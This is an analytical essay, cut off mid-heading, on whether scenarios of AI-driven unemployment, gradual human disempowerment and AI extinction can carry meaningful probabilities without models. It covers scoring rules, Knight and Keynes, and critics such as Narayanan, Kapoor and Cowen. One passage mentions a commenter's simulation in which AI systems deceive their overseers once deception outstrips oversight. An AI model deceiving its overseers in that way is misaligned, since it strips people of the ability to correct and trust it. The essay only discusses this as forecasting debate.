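# Can scenarios of social disruption from powerful AI be given meaningful probabilities without a quantitative model?

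## What a scenario, a probability and a model are

A scenario of social disruption from artificial intelligence (AI) is an account of connected events through which powerful AI systems could upset employment, financial markets or political control. In CitriniResearch's memo *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), companies replace office workers with AI, the dismissed workers spend less, and falling sales lead to more dismissals until US unemployment reaches 10.2% in June 2028. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work that made them necessary. In *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research itself and surpass human abilities within a few years, which people in the field call a fast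 takeoff.

A scenario may come without a probability, but a forecast needs one, along with a way to check the claim afterwards. Many people who discuss scenarios of social disruption from powerful AI give them probabilities, often without using an equation. Whether such a probability is meaningful depends partly on facts about forecasting and partly on how "probability", "model" and "meaningful" are defined. Each word has several uses, and people who disagree about the number are often using the words differently.

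In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well, both because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human labour and thought. If AI supplies the labour and thought more cheaply, that dependence ends. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. People's loss of influence over one system then spreads to the others, because companies can turn economic power into political influence. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a coordinated revolt by machines. It could stop at what the paper calls relative disempowerment, where people stay prosperous while their share of economic decisions shrinks, or go on to absolute disempowerment, where they struggle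 to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial" and list estimating the degree of disempowerment as a task for future research.

### Three things a probability can mean

Suppose that someone gives a probability of 5% to the sentence "US unemployment will exceed 10% by mid-2028 because of AI".

The 5% could be a frequency in past cases. Since 1948 the monthly US unemployment rate has stood above 10% in two episodes, one in 1982–83 and one in 2020. If the years from 1948 to 2025 are divided into two-year blocks, two of the thirty-nine blocks contain such a month, which is about 5%. The set of blocks is the reference class, and the 5% is its base rate. The figure depends on the threshold and on which periods are counted. After the financial crisis of 2008 the rate peaked at exactly 10%, so a threshold of "10% or more" would add a third block and raise the figure to nearly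 8%. Counting only blocks that began with low unemployment, or only periods of rapid technical change, could also give a different figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates this reference class problem with a philosopher's chance of living to 80: he is a man, a non-smoker and a professor, and each group has its own survival rate. The words "because of AI" add a further difficulty, since no past block contains a case of unemployment rising above 10% for that reason. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a frequency in an unending series of trials, held that a single person's probability of death "has no meaning at all for us", accepting that his definition gives no probability to a single case.

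The 5% could also be the output of a model. For example, an economist might simulate the US economy 10,000 times and find that unemployment passes 10% before July 2028 in 500 of the runs. "Because of AI" then has a fairly clear meaning, because the economist can repeat the runs without the AI component and count those that cross the threshold only with it. Philosophers do not usually treat model output as a separate kind of probability, with good reason. The axioms of probability allow anyone to compute new probabilities from old ones, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they leave the starting values open apart from 0 for the impossible and 1 for the certain. A model's 5% therefore has the same standing as its inputs and assumptions.

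The 5% could instead be a degree of belief, also called a subjective probability or credence, which is how strongly one person expects the event given what she knows. The classic definition uses a bet. A person believes something to degree 5% if five cents is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if it happens. This definition constrains her numbers. Suppose she gives 5% to "above 10% because of AI", 5% to "above 10% for some other reason", and only 8% to "above 10% for any reason". An opponent can sell her the first two tickets for five cents each and buy the third from her for eight. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and she loses two cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and no one can make one against a person whose numbers obey the axioms.

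That is a weak constraint, though, because someone who says 60% and someone who says 0.1% can both be consistent. It also helps to know what the number is based on. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a subjective probability with a familiar chance event (5% is a little less likely than four heads in a row) and grading the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak.

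People who argue about whether 5% is *reasonable* often have another kind of probability in mind, the degree to which the available evidence supports the claim, regardless of who believes it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends these evidential probabilities but refuses to define them by a procedure for measuring them. James Joyce, another philosopher, doubts that they exist.

### Where a model begins

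A quantitative model is a set of explicit equations or rules that turn stated inputs into numerical outputs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) places it within a larger exercise with two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The estimates can be words such as "unlikely", fully numerical, or numbers assigned to such categories, as in the UK's National Risk Register, which scores pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid.

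There are many degrees between no model and a full one, and the unemployment sentence can illustrate them. The simplest case is a bare guess, where someone says 10% and gives no reasoning to inspect. A base rate with adjustments is a little easier to inspect. The forecaster starts from the 5% above, raises it to 8% because AI is spreading quickly through office work, and perhaps lowers it again because two years is a short time for firms to reorganise. Others can now dispute the starting point and each adjustment separately, although the forecaster had no rule for the size of the adjustments.

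Next comes a chain of multiplied steps. Let the probability that AI can do most office tasks by the end of 2027 be 0.5. Let the probability that firms then dismiss staff on a large scale be 0.2, and the probability that unemployment passes 10% if both of those things happen be 0.3. The product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. The multiplication is valid only if each later number is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, which is easy to forget. The result is also sensitive. A more worried forecaster who enters 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 arrives at 14%, almost five times as much, without having made any one change that looks extravagant. (All these inputs are invented for the illustration.)

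With a fitted trend, the analyst draws a curve through past unemployment figures, extends it to June 2028, and uses the scatter of past errors to work out how often the rate would exceed 10%. The slope comes from the data, but the analyst decides which years to include and whether the future will resemble them. A calibrated economic model has equations for hiring, wages and household spending, with parameters the economist sets so that the equations reproduce past data. Someone still has to specify how large the AI shock is and how fast it arrives, and past data give little help with either.

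Much of the dispute over "probabilities without a model" is about where in this series to start using the word "model". By the definition above, the chain of three steps is a quantitative model, though a very small one. If such chains count, plenty of published numbers have a model behind them, but very few do if a model must consist of equations estimated from data. A more elaborate model does not necessarily rely less on opinion. Where data are scarce, Touzet and colleagues recommend asking experts for probabilities and running a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values from the range given for each step and reports the spread of results. Such a calculation can be fully quantitative even if every input is somebody's judgement, and they state that quantifying risk always involves some judgement.

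### Calibration and the Brier score

If a number can be mere opinion, it is natural to ask how anyone could tell a good opinion from a bad one. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what then happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the events to which she gives 20% occur. (The economist's "calibrated model" in the last section is a different use of the word: there it means parameters set to fit past data, which is no guarantee of accurate forecasts.)

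Calibration needs many forecasts, and it is not enough. Suppose that Anna gives 20% to each of ten events and two of them happen. Her calibration is perfect, yet she has told nobody which two to expect. Ben gives 50% to four of the events and 5% to the other six, and both events that happen are among his four. He is about as well calibrated as she is and far more useful. A scoring rule, a formula that grades probabilities once the outcome is known, captures the difference. The commonest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It takes the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts:

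Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Anna's two hits add 0.8² = 0.64 each and her eight misses add 0.2² = 0.04 each, so her average is (1.28 + 0.32) / 10 = 0.16. Ben's average is (4 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.0025) / 10, or about 0.10. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

The error is squared so that forecasters expect to gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) and is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

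We can't sensibly pick the better forecaster from their scores on a single event. Suppose one person gives a 3% chance that US unemployment reaches 10%, and another gives a 10% chance. If it stays below 10%, they score 0.0009 and 0.01. Over a hundred comparable events, the first would expect three to happen and the second ten, which starts to be a visible difference, but there are not a hundred comparable transitions to powerful AI.

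### What "meaningful" can require

Some people call a probability meaningful if it can be checked. This requires published resolution criteria for deciding whether the event happened, so that the forecast can be recorded with others. A stricter requirement is that the probability is more informative than a default guess, such as the base rate. Others, especially people who spend public money, want a number they can use to justify a decision to somebody who does not already share the forecaster's view.

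A number can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anna's forecasts can be checked but add nothing to the base rate. A forecaster with a long record like Ben's may be unable to explain how he reached a figure. That figure is informative to people who trust his record, but of little use to a minister who must defend a retraining programme in parliament. The minister could persuade the same parliament with an elaborate model that forecasts worse than the base rate. Someone who calls a probability without a model meaningless could have any of these failures in mind, so it helps to ask which one.

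Scenarios also differ a good deal in how well they can be checked. Unemployment is the easiest case. The US government has run a monthly survey since 1940, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* puts its sample at about 60,000 households. The official rate is the number of people who have no job and are actively looking for one, as a share of everyone who is working or looking. A forecast of "above 10% in June 2028" can be checked that summer, so the first half of the sample sentence is about as checkable as social forecasts get. But the official rate could miss a great deal of disruption, because a dismissed manager who now drives a taxi counts as employed (the Bureau publishes five other measures of underused labour for reasons like this). The survey also does not record whether AI was the cause, so the "because of AI" part of the sentence will need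 an argument.

Loss of human influence has no official statistic or agreed measure, so two careful observers in 2040 might agree on all the data and still disagree about whether it had happened. One candidate measure is workers' share of national income, which Kulveit and colleagues report has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. A forecast that it will fall below 40% by a given year could be checked. But people could keep their influence through ownership or redistribution while wages shrink, or lose it even if wages hold up. Kulveit and colleagues also say that relative disempowerment could occur while the economy grows rapidly and thrives by traditional metrics.

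Some fast-takeoff scenarios end in extinction, which is well defined but would leave nobody to score the forecast, so only survival could ever be recorded. The betting definition of belief also has a problem here, because a prize is worth nothing to a winner who cannot collect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Forecasters can check the earlier part of such a scenario, for instance whether AI systems reach a stated ability by a stated date.

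### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. The arrival of AI that can do most office work looks like uncertainty in his sense.

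John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line sixteen years later in *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937). He wrote that roulette is not uncertain at all, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. On these matters, he wrote, there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." The last two examples resemble the scenarios above. He added that people still have to act, and that they rely on conventions to do so. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, treat current prices as a correct summary of what is to come, and copy one another. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*,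 stresses that Keynes treated uncertainty as a matter of degree, with measurable risk as the special case, so "we simply do not know" describes one end of a scale.

Milton Friedman, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes, said he did not believe Knight's distinction was valid, because we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". This extends the betting definition to all choices. It lets us infer a probability from what someone chooses, but the probability may not be accurate, since people who are badly wrong about the future also make choices.

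Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty less strictly than his reputation suggests. He conceded that when only one instance is at stake, the distinction makes no difference to how people act, since the person deciding turns his opinion into a probability and acts on it. He also thought opinions could become partly measurable. Even if an event belongs to no group of similar events, one person's judgements can be grouped together, and their errors may show some regularity when enough of them are collected. Knight thought this would work, but only "within narrow limits". Scoring forecasters on their past predictions rests on much the same idea.

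## The view that a probability without a model is a guess

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that human extinction caused by AI lies well outside the narrow limits within which Knight thought people's judgements could be measured. They made this argument in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished with a new preface in 2026 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They point out that anyone would ask for evidence if two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor say people forget to ask when the subject is AI, because most of the probabilities they see elsewhere come from a tested method and they assume this one does too.

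### Three ways to convince a sceptic

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in basically three ways. She can argue from past cases (induction), derive the number from a theory of how the event comes about (deduction), or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement because of her track record.

Insurers use induction, counting accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but that is close enough for setting a premium. Political events are harder to estimate this way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known studies of forecasting skill, has observed that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015 but could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder still.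 People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but they argue that none of these is evidence of whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They concede that the difference is one of degree, since no reference class is ever simply the correct one.

One reply is to make estimates from several reference classes and compare them. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) does this for the share of resources now controlled by people that would pass to advanced AI, a question closer to social disruption than extinction is. The starting estimates ran from 5% to 60%, in what Freitas Groff calls a rough exercise with many subjective judgement calls. The exercise gives some reason not to treat the risk as one in a million, but the estimates span a twelvefold range, so the result depends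 mostly on which class is chosen. The same problem came up in the comments on the forum post *Where's the foom?*, where one commenter thought that sceptics start from past technologies, which have been good on balance, while he started from earlier human species, which did badly whenever a new one evolved.

Deduction needs a theory that people can rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and everything except the jewel's location is predictable.

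Narayanan and Kapoor find one real threat to all of humanity whose probability can be calculated from a model, the impact of a large asteroid. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can fit a relation between the energy of impacts and their frequency, and extend it to sizes that nobody has seen. They can use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out the energy at which dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture. The fitted relation then gives the frequency of impacts above that energy. Both steps work because the system is purely physical. With AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the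 asteroid physics, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor rate a 2022 tournament most highly among exercises of this kind. In it, high estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times as large as low estimates from skilled forecasters, and the written reasons contained few quantitative models. A track record could show whom to believe only if skill carries over from one subject to another. Someone who has predicted many elections correctly, for example, would not persuade us that aliens are about to land. Scott Alexander and Molly Hickman, however, have both argued that informed judgement can provide real information in such cases.

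Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a forecaster with a good model must partly guess, because she has to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong, and no model can supply the probability of its own failure. This is true, but it also applies to the asteroid model, which they accept. Every estimate involves some judgement, and that alone does not make estimates about AI worthless.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In most subjects, evidence would reveal a shared bias like this. A few elections would expose forecasters who consistently favoured incumbents, for example, but nothing comparable can correct a community that is too worried about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge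 reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict what other people do.

### What a government owes the public

That burden of proof comes from a view about democracy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it may not base the restriction on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby owes no reason, because listeners can ignore the odds. If a minister relies on a forecaster's probability, the reason for the restriction has to come from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Such a ban would burden particular companies and researchers because of a speculative danger, and "an expert thinks it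 is 10%" does not explain why they should accept that burden.

High stakes make this problem worse. In a cost-benefit analysis, an official multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. When the outcome is the death of billions of people, even a 1% probability is enough to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, so the decision depends heavily on a number produced without a method. Many officials do not do this calculation. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

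A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The principle about reasonable people has a similar weakness. Letting development go ahead also exposes people to a risk, and some of them could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is close to zero. The reader asked that these policies also do good if the risk is high, which seems fair.

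The argument from legitimacy requires reasons that outsiders can inspect, not equations. A base rate with two stated adjustments might provide those reasons better than a large simulation that only its builders understand. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

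Narayanan and Kapoor claim that scoring a forecaster's track record in the ordinary way cannot reveal that the forecaster greatly overestimates rare events. They support this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters, F and G, each forecast a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster. The question is how many forecasts we would have to score before there was a 95% chance that F came out ahead.

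Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that telling F from G would take about a hundred million events under the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and about a trillion under the Brier score. F and G differ only on events whose true probability lies below G's floor of ε = 0.01, and these make up a fraction ε of all events. On them, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is of the order of ε² and ε³. The scores vary from event to event, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. For the advantage to stand out from this variation, the number of events has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score.

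The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different sets of events, and most of the variation is luck in which events each of them drew and how those turned out. People in a forecasting tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G would then receive identical scores on every question whose true probability is 1% or more, so the luck on those questions would cancel.

The following arithmetic for shared questions is not in their essay. Take a question with true probability *p* below ε. Under the Brier score, if the event does not happen, G does worse than F by ε² − *p*². If it does happen, G does better by roughly 2(ε − *p*). Weighting these by their probabilities gives F an expected advantage of (ε − *p*)². The average over all questions, including the 99% on which the two agree, is

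F's average advantage = ∫₀^ε (ε − *p*)² d*p* = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

The variance of the difference comes almost entirely from the rare events that happen:

variance ≈ ∫₀^ε 4*p*(ε − *p*)² d*p* = ε⁴/3

By the normal approximation, F has a 95% chance of being ahead after *N* questions when the average advantage equals 1.645 standard deviations of the average difference. Solving for *N* gives

*N* ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000

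Under the logarithmic score, the average advantage and the variance are both about ε²/4, so *N* ≈ 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000. Either rule therefore requires roughly 100,000 questions, a thousandth of the first published figure and a ten-millionth of the second.

The evidence comes from the questions with a true probability below 1%, which number about 1,000 out of 100,000. G gave each of them 1%, which implies ten events, but only about five happen. The normal approximation is rough with so few events, but it should give the right order of magnitude.

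Much of the original point still holds, because nobody answers 100,000 questions. A forecaster could have a floor of 1% all her life without her ordinary record revealing it. But "undetectable" is too strong. A tournament made up entirely of rare events would need about 1,000 questions, since questions about other events don't help detect the floor. Large errors also show sooner than small ones. If a forecaster gives 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million, probably none of 300 such events will happen, whereas if her 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that (0.99³⁰⁰). Such a tournament would still not show whether skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures extends to AI, and that objection does not depend on any scoring rule.

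Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0 to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so one with only a range in mind has reason to report a number towards its upper end. They specify in a note that her expected score is best if she reports the mean of her range, while the median may be closer to what she believes. But if she thinks 1% and one in 10,000 are equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give the event a chance of about 0.5%. Reporting that number is not an exaggeration, even though it is fifty times the lower figure.

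### Where there are data

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower objection than many people who cite them. In the 2026 preface they write that quantifying forecasts is generally good, and that it is impossible specifically for extinction from AI. Narayanan advises a panel of experts that makes numerical forecasts about AI. He and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them, and they do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. The original essay describes forecasts of AI's economic effects as "more achievable and meaningful". Preparing for economic disruption costs less than halting a technology, so they think it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts the forecast behind it.

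Their three tests give a different result for unemployment. Induction can draw on past cases, since US unemployment has passed 10% twice since 1948, and financial crises have occurred many times in many countries. Economists also have theories of how job losses spread through an economy. Economic forecasters publish predictions every quarter, so they acquire track records. The probabilities are also not tiny. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to a set of comparable events, another gives 10%, and the first is right. By the method above, she would need about 65 shared questions to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score. Questions about sharp rises in unemployment across countries and years could provide that many.

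Adding the words "because of AI" brings back part of the problem, since neither the record nor the theories show how large the shock will be. A forecaster can defend the base rate to a sceptic, but she has much less evidence for the amount she adds to it.

A second reader of the 2024 essay objected that AI risk has no baseline like the one for asteroid strikes. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a strike assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and use that estimate to judge whether a deflection mission is worth its cost. But people build AI, and companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of improving a product. He concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are entirely useless. For unemployment forecasts, the objection is a reason to state what response is assumed. "Above 10% if Congress passes no new relief" and "above 10% whatever Congress does"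 are different forecasts, and a minister deciding on relief needs the first.

Forecasters can also make a question checkable by narrowing it until the answer hardly matters. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 was 96% when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They agreed with the number, but the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they did not think exam results could even show whether AI will replace workers.

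Their argument applies almost unchanged to one kind of social disruption, the loss of human influence. This loss has no agreed measure or close precedent and might take decades, so a forecaster who gives it a 20% probability cannot use any of the three ways of convincing a sceptic. On this view, the 10% in a story about unemployment should be treated quite differently from the 20% in a story about disempowerment, although neither came from a model.

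### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, distrusts all long-range scenarios. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) wrote that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuel use had any real idea of the changes that would follow. He argues that people can foresee the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that no one is good at predicting the medium or long term. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is considered unlikely, including extinction.

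Cowen also has an explanation for why intelligent people become convinced by such scenarios. He argues that destroying something is easier than creating it, so a story of destruction is easier to tell than an account of how a society holds together under strain. The longer people argue, the more pessimistic they become, and they slip into what he calls an "illusion of predictability". He was writing about extinction, but the point fits stories of economic collapse at least as well. The spiral of dismissals in CitriniResearch's memo takes one sentence to explain, while the things that might interrupt it, such as cheaper services, new kinds of work and emergency legislation, are scattered and harder to picture. This is a good reason to lower the probability of a vivid scenario, but Cowen gives no way to calculate by how much.

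But "every specific scenario is unlikely" is also a probability judgement without a model. Scott Alexander calls the step from "we cannot know" to "it will probably be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. Many unlikely scenarios can also add up to a likely outcome. There may be hundreds of ways for AI to put large numbers of people out of work, each improbable, and their combined probability could still be high. Cowen seems to accept this for disruption in general, since he expects great upheavals in people's fortunes and a large absolute amount of harm, though he expects the good to outweigh it. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, he later signed a statement that AI could bring both immense wealth and large-scale job displacement.

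Cowen wanted people who fear AI to publish a model of the risk. In his April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, he asked for a refereed paper in a leading journal with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" showing that the risk is fairly high. He had asked GPT-4 and a number of well-informed people, and none of them could name such a paper. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He invited authors with rejected papers to post them online with the referees' reports. He also said that the absence of such a paper did not make the claims wrong.

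The next month Cowen repeated the challenge on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, as quoted in the forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. He said that anyone can look at a model of COVID or climate change, decide whether they like it, and see it tested against data, but that he had not found "a single model done" for extinction from AI. When the journal *Nature* published an editorial in June dismissing talk of an AI doomsday, Cowen sided with the people warning of one. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that he advised them to publish and submit to peer review out of respect, and that they would never persuade most scientists without doing so.

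A user of Manifold, a prediction-market site, opened a market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an actual mathematical model of the risk. The outcome depended on Cowen's opinion, which left much room for dispute over what counts as a model. One commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge* pointed to a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another commenter had built a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. He sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but "not actual evidence".

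Others thought the request for a model was misconceived. A commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge* imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a tested mathematical model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Anyone who foresaw the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about the invention of weapons. The analogy shows that a danger can be real even when nobody can model it. It doesn't help in assigning a probability, though, because someone with an equally good story about another animal would have been wrong.

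*Where's the foom?* ("foom" is slang for a sudden jump in AI abilities) is sympathetic to Cowen and describes a search of several days for the paper. The best precedents were physics calculations, such as the work at Los Alamos in the 1940s on whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A commenter said the difference was that those physicists could draw on an established science, whereas no general science of intelligence exists. Others have since produced explicit models, including *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which expresses the arguments as probability distributions. Cowen asked for the reasoning to be both laid out and tested against data. Only the first is possible for extinction, while economists who study unemployment can attempt both.

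### The Hubinger estimate

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. Similar numbers had circulated for years, but his reached a much larger public. Jake Gold, a software engineer, objected within days in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). He argued that a percentage from someone in that job implies expertise and evidence, yet no established field has a record of predicting such events. Gold accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, and he wants researchers to keep warning the public, but in words. Verbal warnings can be ambiguous, however, since "serious risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another.

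In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) asks what such a forecast is for. He lists some common uses of prediction: making conversation, attracting attention, building a reputation and, sometimes, helping people to decide. Even an accurate forecast can fail to help people decide. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they did not think seriously about whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles, which was what the company needed to know. Harford says they should have hired a science-fiction writer.

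The same could happen with jobs. A government might have an excellent forecast of the unemployment rate in 2028 and still not know whether the unemployed will be junior programmers or lorry drivers, which it would need to know to plan a retraining programme. The planners needed a scenario more than a number. But once they had thought of the laptop, they would have needed some idea of how likely it was to succeed to decide how much money to move into it.

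Harford also mentions a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI-caused losses of many sizes, starting from a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size and might learn something from them about larger ones. This is close to the reasoning about asteroids that Narayanan and Kapoor said would not transfer. It could work for financial losses if large ones come about in the same way as small ones, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

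Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is more concerned with what predictions do to the people who hear them. In *Prophecy* (2026), she writes that estimates of AI catastrophe are scattered because "we are clueless". She told The Irish Times that attention to them increases the danger, since frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to whoever promises safety. She adds that many of the executives who make the decisions bear less of the risk than everyone else. These are good reasons to be careful about publicising a number, but they have no bearing on whether it is accurate. Véliz also says that the low estimates by skilled forecasters are probably closer to the truth than the high ones, which she could not judge if the numbers were wholly uninformative.

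The computer scientist Ben Recht would not be satisfied by the model Cowen wants. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argues that charts and simulations give prophets of doom an "illusory objectivity", citing World3, the computer model behind the forecasts of environmental collapse in *The Limits to Growth*. He draws on two scholars of science and politics, Sheila Jasanoff and Daniel Sarewitz. Jasanoff calls quantified risk assessments "technologies of hubris" because they turn a question about values into a technical one and so exclude most of the people the decision affects. Sarewitz argues that more research rarely settles a political dispute, because each side can always find a new uncertainty to argue about. On this view, a formal model could make matters worse by giving a guess more authority than it deserves. The two economists and the two Princeton computer scientists would presumably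 disagree, at least about subjects where data can show a model to be wrong.

According to Recht, *AI 2027* is built from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors, so it records what companies with enormous budgets intend to do. He calls such scenarios design documents rather than forecasts, and he is not impressed when parts of them come true. Yet a well-funded plan is evidence about the future. If the largest AI companies all intend to automate office work, that should raise anyone's estimate that they will manage it, though by less than the companies would like. It is weaker evidence about what follows, because no company plans the unemployment rate or the responses of dismissed workers, voters and central banks.

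## The view that informed judgement can yield a real probability

Narayanan, Kapoor and Cowen all treat a probability as a claim that needs a method behind it. A tradition that began in the 1920s treats it instead as a measure of how strongly a person believes something. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, developed the idea in 1926 while criticising Keynes, who held that most probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the odds at which someone would bet on it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed much the same theory and gave its best-known statement in 1937. On this betting definition, a forecaster's 10% is a real probability whether or not she used an equation.

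Bets are an imperfect measure of belief, because some people dislike gambling and a dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. The American statistician Leonard Savage therefore replaced bets with choices of every kind. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the example of a man finishing an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away.

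Savage gives no numbers, but suppose each egg in the omelette is worth 1, washing the saucer subtracts 0.1, and *p* is the probability that the egg is rotten.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | 6 | 0 | 6 − 6*p* |
| Break into a saucer | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 − *p* |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The saucer is the best choice if *p* is between 2% and 90%, so a man who chooses it behaves as though his probability is in that range. Other choices would narrow the range further. Savage proved that if a person's choices among all possible acts obey a short list of axioms, those choices determine one probability for each event and a scale of how much the person values each outcome.

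### What a Dutch book proves

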